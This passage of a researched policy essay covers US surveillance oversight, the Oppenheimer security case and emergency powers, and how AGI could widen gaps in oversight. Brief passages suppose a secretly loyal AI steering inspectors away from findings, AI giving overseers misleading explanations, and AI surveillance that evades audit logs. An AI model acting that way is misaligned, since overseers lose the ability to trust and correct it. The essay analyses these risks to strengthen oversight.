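Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush, who faced an election that November, then agreed to change the programme. Comey later told the inspectors general that the original legal analysis "entailed ignoring an act of Congress", a remark Speaker Pelosi's office quoted in 2009.

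The revolt restored some legal supervision, but the public learned nothing about it. In July 2004 the FISA court secretly allowed the NSA to resume bulk collection of internet records, the activity that had caused most of the dispute. The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. One of its sources was a Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm.

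Congress responded in 2008 with a law that brought the wiretapping under the FISA court but also legalised much of it and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits. The law also ordered the inspectors general to investigate, and they found that most of the programme's leads had no connection to terrorism. Bulk collection of Americans' phone records continued in secret until 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order authorising it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

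### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began investigating the CIA's detention and torture of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it had supplied. It gave them more than six million pages of documents and promised not to look at their side of the network.

The staff found among the documents an internal CIA review whose conclusions contradicted what the agency was telling the committee. CIA officials wanted to know how the staff had obtained it. In January 2014 agency employees searched the staff's side of the network, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider a criminal case against the staff.

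The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, made the search public in a Senate speech on 11 March. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the committee. In July the CIA's inspector general reported that five employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly accessed the staff's files, and that the request for a prosecution was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised.

The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment. But the committee finished its work and published a long summary that December.

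### What exposure depended on

The programmes mostly became public because somebody leaked or stole a secret. A leak is more likely when more people know. If each insider had a one in 200 chance of going to a journalist each year, a secret shared by 1,000 people would last about ten weeks on average, while one shared by 20 people would last ten years. The real rate varies over time, but the calculation helps explain how SHAMROCK survived for three decades, since very few NSA officials dealt with the companies. AI that replaced most of the analysts on a programme would also remove most of its potential leakers.

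Senior officials would probably keep the power to refuse for longer. If a law requires the attorney general's signature, a person still has to sign, however much of the work AI does. But Comey's refusal relied on a review by Goldsmith and his colleagues. An obedient legal AI could give a president what Yoo provided, a secret legal opinion that nobody else checks.

A refusal can work even without good motives. In 1970 President Nixon approved the Huston Plan, which would have allowed intelligence agencies to burgle homes and open mail. He withdrew it within days because FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover objected, and Hoover seems to have cared more about protecting the FBI than about anyone's rights. Rivalry between agencies therefore gives some protection against abuse, but that protection could be lost if they all used the same AI system.

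Records are the most likely to survive, although digital storage makes them easier to steal and to delete. The burglars in Media carried off about a thousand documents in suitcases, whereas Snowden could copy far more on his own. The CIA destroyed its videotapes of interrogations in 2005, but Senate staff reconstructed what had happened from written cables about the same sessions that survived elsewhere in the agency's files.

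### Surveillance law in late 2026

The main legacy of the 2008 law is Section 702 of FISA. It allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The FISA court approves the procedures once a year. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material, according to *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (McDaniel, 2026).

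The collection also picks up Americans' communications with the targets, and agencies can then search it for a particular American's messages. A federal court in New York ruled in *Hasbajrami* that such a search presumptively needs a warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. Congress has not adopted that rule. When it renewed the law in 2024, it required FBI agents to record a reason and get approval for each search. But the renewal also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance, as Goitein (2026) told Congress.

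The FBI soon broke the new rules. A filter let its staff select a case file and read the messages of people in contact with foreign targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Justice Department decided that using the filter counted as searching the raw data. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), an advocacy briefing, says nobody had counted or audited these searches, so the true total for 2024 is unknown. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025. Its reported searches for Americans rose 35% that year, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

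That figure may also be incomplete. On 17 March 2026 the FISA court issued another opinion, which remains classified. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, it describes a similar FBI filter and comparable tools at the NSA and CIA. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" (Wyden, 2026). The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the opinion before Congress voted on renewing the law, according to Wyden's office (*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026).

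In mid-September, the administration missed a legal deadline for releasing the opinion, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. It was still withholding the opinion in late October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused it of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Jay Clayton, the official responsible for declassification, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

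Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. Collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which two Republican committee chairmen, days before the lapse, asked the administration to draft an executive order that could fill the gap if necessary. A president who used such an order to replace the law would come close to repeating what Bush did in 2001, but with encouragement from members of Congress.

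In November some Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets, although Wyden and others demanded major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

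### How AGI could widen the gap

AGI would make it cheap to examine everything an agency collects, the danger that worried Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. If an analyst in 1975 needed two minutes for each SHAMROCK telegram, reading 150,000 a month would have taken about 30 full-time staff. A current AI model could read that many in a day, probably for less than one analyst's daily wage.

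The FISA court has already ruled on how the law applies to some automated analysis. It approved new NSA procedures in 2023 and a CIA tool in 2024, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. Under the NSA's rules, software can "identify, curate, label, or organize" raw data without conducting a search. A search occurs when a person sees the information or when a machine acts on it, for instance by putting somebody on a no-fly list. The note defends this distinction on the grounds that information that stays inside a computer hasn't yet exposed anyone.

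The rule is reasonable for software that builds an index, but it would be harder to justify for AGI. A capable system might label every message it held by the sender's political views before anyone queried it. An official who later requested the results would need a foreign-intelligence reason, but an auditor would find only one search in the log, even though nearly all the surveillance had already taken place.

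In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025), a law professor who advised the Biden White House on national security, compares secret government work to a black box that the public can't see into. AI adds another box inside it, because even the officials who use a system may not know why it reached a conclusion. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that agencies are racing to adopt these systems, mostly in classified settings.

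Goldsmith could read Yoo's opinions and find the mistakes. An overseer who asked why an AI had marked someone as a threat might receive a fluent explanation that had little to do with how the system produced its answer. Today's models already have this problem, though better research tools might reduce it. It would matter most where officials had stopped making their own assessments and had nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

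AGI could also widen the gap between what the agencies know and what their overseers know. Rockefeller could not judge a programme designed by human engineers, and a senator with no technical staff would find it much harder to question an agency with thousands of expert AI systems. Secrecy rules may also stop a senator who knows the truth from telling the public. In March 2013 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information, and the public found out from Snowden three months later.

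In a 2023 article for Lawfare, Deeks proposed that Congress regulate the riskiest national security AI much as it regulates covert action, which a president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. This would be a good defence against another SHAMROCK, because an agency could not run such a system for decades without telling the president. It would help less against another Stellar Wind, because Bush personally and repeatedly renewed that NSA programme.

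### Can the watchers keep up?

Goldsmith himself takes a more hopeful view of the period after 2001. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that Bush and Barack Obama faced closer scrutiny than earlier wartime presidents. Government lawyers reviewed military operations, inspectors general investigated the CIA, advocacy groups took detainees' cases to the Supreme Court, and reporters repeatedly published secrets. Franklin Roosevelt had faced no comparable scrutiny. Goldsmith thinks this scrutiny forced real changes, and that policies lasted longer once Congress and the courts had approved them.

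The comparison with earlier presidents is convincing. SHAMROCK lasted 30 years, while the warrantless wiretapping stayed secret for about four. The Senate committee also published its findings on torture despite the CIA's search. But Goldsmith wrote before Snowden's leaks, which showed that judges and members of Congress could supervise a programme for years without the public knowing it existed. A president can also remove some of the overseers, as Donald Trump did when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025 and, soon afterwards, the Democratic members of the board that reviews surveillance for threats to privacy.

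AI could make the remaining overseers much more effective. Senate staff spent years reviewing the CIA's six million pages, which an AI assistant could have searched and compared within days. It could also explain technical matters to a senator whose staff lacked clearance. Human auditors usually check only a sample of an agency's searches, but software could check them all and flag an official who repeatedly looked up political opponents. With complete logs, investigators would no longer need stolen documents or a retired official's disclosures to find out who had ordered what.

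The FBI's filter shows a weakness in this plan. The bureau recorded only a few thousand searches a year, few enough for people to examine. Auditors missed the others because the FBI had not treated them as searches, and an automated auditor using the same log would have missed them too. Overseers would therefore have to decide for themselves what the system must record, and test whether it does.

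They would also need equipment that the agency could not control. The CIA searched the computers it had supplied for the Senate's investigators to work on. If an agency supplied the AI that its inspectors used, it could read their questions to learn what they were looking for, and a secretly loyal model could steer them away from it.

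## The Oppenheimer case: personnel security and domestic surveillance

The intelligence agencies mostly spied on people outside their own offices. An AGI project would also have to watch its own staff, because one employee might be able to leak everything it had built. The atomic bomb project faced the same problem. Its security officers and their successors came to investigate scientists' friends, relatives and opinions, and in 1954 they ended the government career of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design.

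### Why a laboratory would watch its staff

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone with a stolen copy of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. A country could therefore spend years gaining a lead and lose it in one theft. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals who expected superintelligence to be decisive would consider espionage justified, so a race gives them more reason to steal.

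RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military assault on the data centre. The experts disagreed about many of these but generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger. RAND described five levels of security. Level 2 is mostly good industry practice. Protection against insiders starts at Level 3, which reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that prevents copying, and monitors what they do. Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. At Level 5, nobody enters the secure area unsupervised, and the protection matches that of Top Secret intelligence. No company could reach Level 5 in 2024, and RAND expected that a company would need the national security agencies' help to do so.

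AI companies have since used these levels as a common standard. Google DeepMind referred to them in its February 2025 safety framework. That May, Anthropic limited how much data can leave its network and required a second person's approval for sensitive access, but it did not require these measures to stop sophisticated insiders.

Weights are also easier to secure than knowledge. In a later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND points out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that protecting this knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated sites and intensive vetting of staff.

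Insiders have already stolen information from technology companies. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against a Google engineer for copying AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes an earlier case in which prosecutors accused Twitter staff of passing users' private information to Saudi officials.

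In the latest case, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested a Saudi engineer on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to work out who had planted the device. According to the criminal complaint, a newly installed camera then filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI says it has no sign that he took weights or source code. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial will start on 20 January 2027.

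### From the bomb project to the civil service

During the war, Army agents opened Oppenheimer's mail, listened to his phone calls and followed him when he visited a former girlfriend who was a communist. His wife and brother had also belonged to the Communist Party. Army security officers wanted to refuse him a clearance, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, overruled them in July 1943 because he thought the project needed Oppenheimer.

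Oppenheimer did give security officials some cause for concern. His friend Haakon Chevalier had told him about a man who could pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he waited months to report the approach and then invented a story to protect Chevalier.

He was one of many people under investigation. From September 1943 the project's security staff looked into about 100 suspected cases of espionage, 200 of sabotage and more than 1,000 of possible subversion, according to the Army's official history.

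The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, required the FBI to investigate and report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person could see restricted data. Restricted data covered almost everything about making atomic weapons and their fuel, so the rule applied to anyone who needed to know how the technology worked. The commission reviewed Oppenheimer's wartime file in 1947 and cleared him again.

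In March 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty checks for the whole civilian federal workforce. This was only partly an extension of atomic security to other offices. Congress had already banned federal employees from belonging to revolutionary parties in 1939, and Truman was also responding to a Soviet spy ring in Canada and to Republican claims that he was soft on communism.

The government then made it easier to dismiss people. Under the 1947 order, a board needed "reasonable grounds" to believe an employee was disloyal. From 1951 it needed only a reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. President Eisenhower's order of April 1953 allowed an agency to keep someone only if that was "clearly consistent" with national security. It also listed heavy drinking and "sexual perversion" as reasons for concern, and agencies used it to force out thousands of gay employees.

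Historians estimate that the government screened more than five million people between 1947 and 1956 and dismissed about 2,700, or roughly one in 1,850. By the same estimates, some 12,000 more resigned while under suspicion or because they were unwilling to go through the process. In 1950 the head of Truman's Loyalty Review Board told senators that the programme had not found a single case of espionage. It may still have deterred some spies or led them to resign, but it was a very inefficient way to find them.

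### The hearing

In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a government committee that recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him enemies in the Air Force and on the Atomic Energy Commission. He was still advising the government on nuclear policy in November 1953, when William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower suspended his access to secrets. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, offered him the chance to resign quietly, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead.

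The commission's charges against Oppenheimer mostly concerned his communist friends and relatives, and nearly all of this information was already in his file when the commission cleared him in 1947. One charge concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

The hearing before a three-member board began in April 1954 and lasted almost four weeks. The board had already spent a week reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's phone and sent Strauss reports on his conversations with his lawyers.

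Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the 1946 law as he understood it, even though he had insisted on hiring him in 1943. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired.

The commissioners wrote that they based their decision on Oppenheimer's associations and on defects of character, including his lies about Chevalier, and that they attached no importance to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which he once directed, says instead that the decision rested on his associations and his opposition to the bomb, and had nothing to do with mishandling secrets. His opposition was the main reason his opponents wanted him gone, and the vague standard of "character" let them remove him without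 admitting it.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

### How far vetting spread

A security system can expand in several directions, and the atomic era has examples of each.

| Expansion | Example | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| **From secrets to opinions** | The charges against Oppenheimer included his advice on the hydrogen bomb | The commission dropped that ground but still removed him |
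| **From staff to relatives** | In 1953 the Air Force tried to discharge Milo Radulovich, a reserve officer, over his father's and sister's politics | A television report caused an outcry, and he kept his commission |
| **From secret work to ordinary jobs** | A food and drug inspector, Kendrick Cole, lost his job over alleged communist associations | In 1956 the Supreme Court confined such dismissals to jobs that affect national security |
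| **From government to universities** | In 1949 Congress required FBI checks on students with atomic energy fellowships, even for unclassified research | The checks remained, but most students never held these fellowships |

The spread of investigations to relatives and friends is most clearly connected to atomic security, because the 1946 Act required investigators to examine associations. The fellowship rule also came directly from the atomic programme. The civil service programme has a much weaker connection, since it had other causes. Universities also had their own reasons for demanding loyalty. The University of California sacked 31 academics in 1950 for refusing to sign an anti-communist oath, and the state's highest court ordered their reinstatement two years later.

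Judges, reporters and voters stayed free enough to limit these programmes, and the United States remained a democracy, but the limits came late. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, lost his university post in 1949 after admitting that he had been a communist, and he spent much of the next decade raising cattle.

The greatest harm to the political order was probably the loss of independent advice. A scientist who watched the hearing could conclude that advising the government not to build a weapon might one day be used as evidence against him. An AGI project would need people willing to give such advice, especially if its leaders wanted the AI to do something illegal.

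### What AI would change

RAND's account of how spies recruit people shows why security officers would want to look into employees' opinions again. A recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target, telling an employee who wants more openness that a leak would serve the public, or one who thinks AI is advancing too fast that it would slow the company down. RAND gives these examples to warn companies about manipulation, but an official who knows this tactic also has a reason to keep a list of employees who favour openness or caution. Those employees are also the most likely to report a secret loyalty or an unlawful order.

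RAND warns that a foreign government can threaten an employee's family, so a careful investigator will also ask who those relatives are and where they live.

Prosecutors in the OpenAI case have already drawn attention to the engineer's family and friends. They said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, as Constantin reports. They also pointed out that, after his arrest, his wife and baby flew out of the United States on tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting). These facts could suggest help from a foreign state, or only that the wife has a relative in the Saudi military.

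Prosecutors have not so far charged the engineer with spying. In late November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing a lack of evidence that he was working for the Saudi government, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had conceded that they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft, although they denied that the investigation was over (凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026)). A clearance board could have acted on doubt alone, but prosecutors must prove a particular crime, and the judge has pressed them to share their evidence with the defence.

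The Army needed agents to follow Oppenheimer, so it had to choose its targets, but a laboratory could have a model read every message its employees send at work. Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and its software flags 80% of the spies and 1% of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. If investigators then looked into ten relatives and friends of each person flagged, they would scrutinize more than 500 people to find four spies.

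The US government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, but software now continuously searches criminal, financial and other records on millions of them. In 2024 the government began extending these checks to employees in "public trust" jobs that involve no secrets. This is a modern case of vetting spreading to ordinary jobs, although the software looks for things like arrests and debts, which are better evidence of risk than political opinions.

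Foreign-born researchers would probably be affected first. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. American security clearances normally require citizenship. If a joint project adopted that rule, it would lose many of its best people or need thousands of exceptions, each granted at an official's discretion.

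The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950 it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, over suspected communist links. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

### The case for vetting

Soviet spies did get into the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an American machinist, also passed on secrets. Nobody caught them during the war, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design.

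Political opinions would have been useful evidence in these cases, since all three men had communist sympathies. But many other people on the project had similar views and never spied, so such views could justify a closer look at someone's access but not dismissal. A ban on foreigners would have stopped Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass, who both came from New York, and it would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor.

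Weak security could also endanger the country's own political order. An employee who copied the weights could sell them to a foreign state or give them to someone planning a coup. A usurper could easily capture a project with no protection against insiders, so a project that avoids intrusive vetting would still need some vetting.

Security measures that restrict access do much less political harm than those that assess employees' loyalty. If two employees must approve every copy of the weights, neither the project nor the FBI needs to know their political views. Such a rule also restrains a chief executive or a president's appointee, whereas investigating employees' loyalty gives those leaders more power over people who might refuse their orders.

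RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted only a few dozen. Software that prevents copying could let many more people use a model without being able to steal it, so the most intrusive checks could be limited to a small group. But a project that also wants to protect its know-how has to vet almost every researcher, as the 1946 Act required. A government in a close race has more reason to vet this widely, because its rival could use a new training method within weeks.

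The law can also limit the grounds for dismissal. Congress could require a link between a person's conduct and a specific security risk, and forbid officials to dismiss people for their political opinions or merely for a relative's nationality. American workers already have more protection than Oppenheimer had. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an engineer who had lost his clearance and his job without being able to question his accusers. The Court found that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised that procedure. Since 1995, people who lose a clearance have generally had a right to written reasons and an appeal.

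But these appeals usually stay inside the executive branch. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that judges should not normally second-guess a decision to refuse a clearance. Presidents can also use clearances to punish opponents. In spring 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had worked for his critics or hired them. District judges struck down the orders against all four firms that sued, but other firms made deals with the White House instead.

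An AI researcher would have less power to resist than a large law firm, and a national project might be the only place to do the most advanced work. An appeal to a body outside the project would help if that body could see the secret evidence and reinstate the researcher.

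## The US National Emergencies Act: why emergency powers outlast emergencies

A president can pressure the staff of a secret project through their security clearances. Emergency laws also give the president power over companies and people without clearances. Congress wrote these laws for short crises, but presidents have kept some emergencies in force for decades.

### What the Senate found in 1973

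In January 1973 a special Senate committee began to study how to end the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The senators who proposed the study thought this was the only emergency in force, but the committee found three more. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in the banking crisis of March 1933, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971.

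Nobody in the government had a full list of the powers that these emergencies made available. The Air Force had put the federal code on computer tape, so Senate committee staff searched it for phrases such as "national emergency" and "invasion", then sorted through several thousand results (Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers, 1976). They found 470 provisions. According to the *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, 1973), the president could use them to seize property, restrict travel and control all transport and communication. Together they gave him "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

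Frank Church, who later led the inquiry into the intelligence agencies, co-chaired the committee. The committee's work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on the four old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The Act requires a president to publish each declaration and name the laws he intends to use, but it doesn't define an emergency. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* describes the Act's main safeguards: an emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would regularly consider whether to end it, and Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature.

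### How Congress lost its veto

The last safeguard lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House of Representatives used a special power to overrule the judge by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can't change people's legal rights this way. Both houses must pass a measure and then send it to the president, who may veto it.

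The ruling also made Congress's method of ending emergencies unconstitutional. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the original Act, a majority in each house could end an emergency. Now, if the president vetoes the resolution, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force.

This mattered in 2019, after President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

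South Korea's rule is much stricter on the president than the American one. A simple majority of the National Assembly could end Yoon's martial law, and he had no veto. Under the American rule, he could have vetoed the result, and lawmakers would have needed a second vote to override him.

The six-month review has become optional in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) explains that the House and Senate treat it as a chance to vote on an emergency if a member proposes ending it. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution, so it didn't test whether Congress can end an emergency when the president objects.

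The United States has been in a declared emergency continuously since November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, about 50 of them still in force. Trump had made 11 declarations since returning to office. Presidents from Reagan to Biden averaged about seven per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis printed in The Spokesman-Review (2025).

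Most of these emergencies only impose sanctions on foreigners, so the total sounds more alarming than it is. The powers a declaration can unlock are more worrying. The Brennan Center has catalogued well over a hundred of these statutory powers. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) writes that nearly 100 provisions set no meaningful condition except the declaration itself.

### The ratchet effect

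The best-known explanation of why such powers accumulate is the ratchet effect: powers that grow in a crisis tend to shrink only partly afterwards. The economist Robert Higgs set it out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew in jumps during the two world wars and the Depression, and that after each crisis it gave back some of its new powers but remained larger than it would otherwise have been.

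Higgs cared more about the range of decisions the government could make than about how much it spent. He thought crises left behind agencies, laws and court rulings that later officials could reuse. In his view, crises also changed people's opinions, because citizens who had lived with a new power found it less shocking the next time.

The Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917 fits his account well. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the emergency laws. Congress repealed all but this Act and a food-control measure. In March 1933 Roosevelt used the Act to close the country's banks, although the country was at peace. Lyndon Johnson used it in 1968 to limit American investment abroad. In 1977 Congress restricted the Act to wartime and passed a peacetime replacement, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Trump used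 IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world.

Governments have also given up many emergency powers. Wilson's wartime economic agencies closed soon after the armistice, and the United States ended most rationing and price controls within about two years of the Second World War. In 2005 George W. Bush suspended a wage law after Hurricane Katrina and restored it within two months. Powers seem more likely to disappear when they annoy many voters every day, as rationing did. The 1917 Act bothered hardly anyone between the end of the First World War and 1933, so nobody had much reason to repeal it.

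The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how large the American government would have become without the crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe. This is a good objection to crisis as a general explanation of big government, but a weaker one to the claim about legal powers, since anyone can trace the 1917 Act from one use to the next.

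Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* (2026) that the attacks of September 2001 began an expansion of executive power that has never reversed. That is slightly overstated, because Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But the emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks was still in force in mid-2026.

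### Do emergencies damage democracies?

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They found that democracies were 59% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. In the version published in 2021, the figure was 75%. These are relative increases. If four in every hundred democracies declined in a year without an emergency, a 75% increase would raise that to seven, so most democracies under a state of emergency would still not decline that year.

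It is hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A war or an economic collapse can lead to a state of emergency and also weaken democracy by itself. A leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency because it is convenient, in which case the decline might have happened anyway. According to *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), an emergency would suit such a leader because it lets him get around democratic limits while appearing to respect the constitution. Lührmann and Rooney partly accept the problem of causation when they compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse.

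The two effects are hard to separate in Turkey's case. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that lasted two years. His government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and narrowly won a referendum that enlarged his powers. Turkish democracy had been declining before the coup attempt, but Erdoğan could hardly have dismissed so many people so quickly by ordinary means.

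India recovered from emergency rule. Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, censored the press and jailed tens of thousands of people. She called an election in 1977 and lost it, and the next parliament made emergencies harder to declare. More recently, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the Indian government has issued so many presidential orders that the practice amounts to "undeclared rule by executive decree". A leader who can govern by decree has less need to declare an emergency.

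*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, also suggests that emergency powers are not the main problem. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by enlarging the state's repressive apparatus and encouraging hostile populist politics. If the same holds for an AGI race, a permanent security apparatus around the laboratories could do more harm than the emergency declaration that justified it.

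The 59% and 75% figures also don't transfer easily to the United States, where an emergency may do no more than freeze a few foreigners' bank accounts. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney recognised that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's, though they still thought the border emergency raised real risks. Their evidence is a good reason to worry about emergencies that let a president bypass the legislature at home, but it has little bearing on routine sanctions.

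### AI as grounds for an emergency

The US government has already used competition over AI to justify a national emergency. President Biden declared it in August 2023 over American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, and Trump renewed it in August 2025. Biden's AI order of October 2023 also relied partly on an emergency that Barack Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015. One part of the order would have required cloud companies to report foreigners who used their computers to train powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but has kept renewing Obama's emergency.

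The energy emergency is closer to a domestic policy for the AI race. Trump declared it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and said that America's technological lead depended on a reliable supply of power. The next day, at the announcement of the Stargate data-centre venture, he promised to use emergency declarations to help get it built. An order that April named AI data centres as a cause of rising demand for electricity.

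Federal agencies have used the energy emergency to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, according to Diamond. Trump renewed it in January 2026 without offering a new explanation. Diamond considers the emergency a pretext, because the administration was obstructing wind power while claiming an energy shortage. In 2025 the administration's hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity. AI's demand for electricity is real, but a government that believed there was a shortage would have had good reason to let those wind projects continue.

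An emergency declared over AGI itself could give a president several kinds of power over AI companies.

| Law | What it allows | Possible use against an AI company | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act waiver** | Federal investment in industry without the usual restrictions | Pay for chip factories or data centres on the government's terms | Congress must still provide the money |
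| **Communications Act, section 606** | Closing or taking over radio stations and, in some cases, wire networks | Disconnect a data centre | The power over wires requires a war or threat of war |
| **IEEPA** | Blocking dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Cut off foreign investors, customers or suppliers | The threat must come largely from abroad |

The first of these is already in use. Trump has invoked the energy emergency to waive limits in the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Brennan Center lists five presidential determinations under that Act that expanded the emergency on a single day in April 2026.

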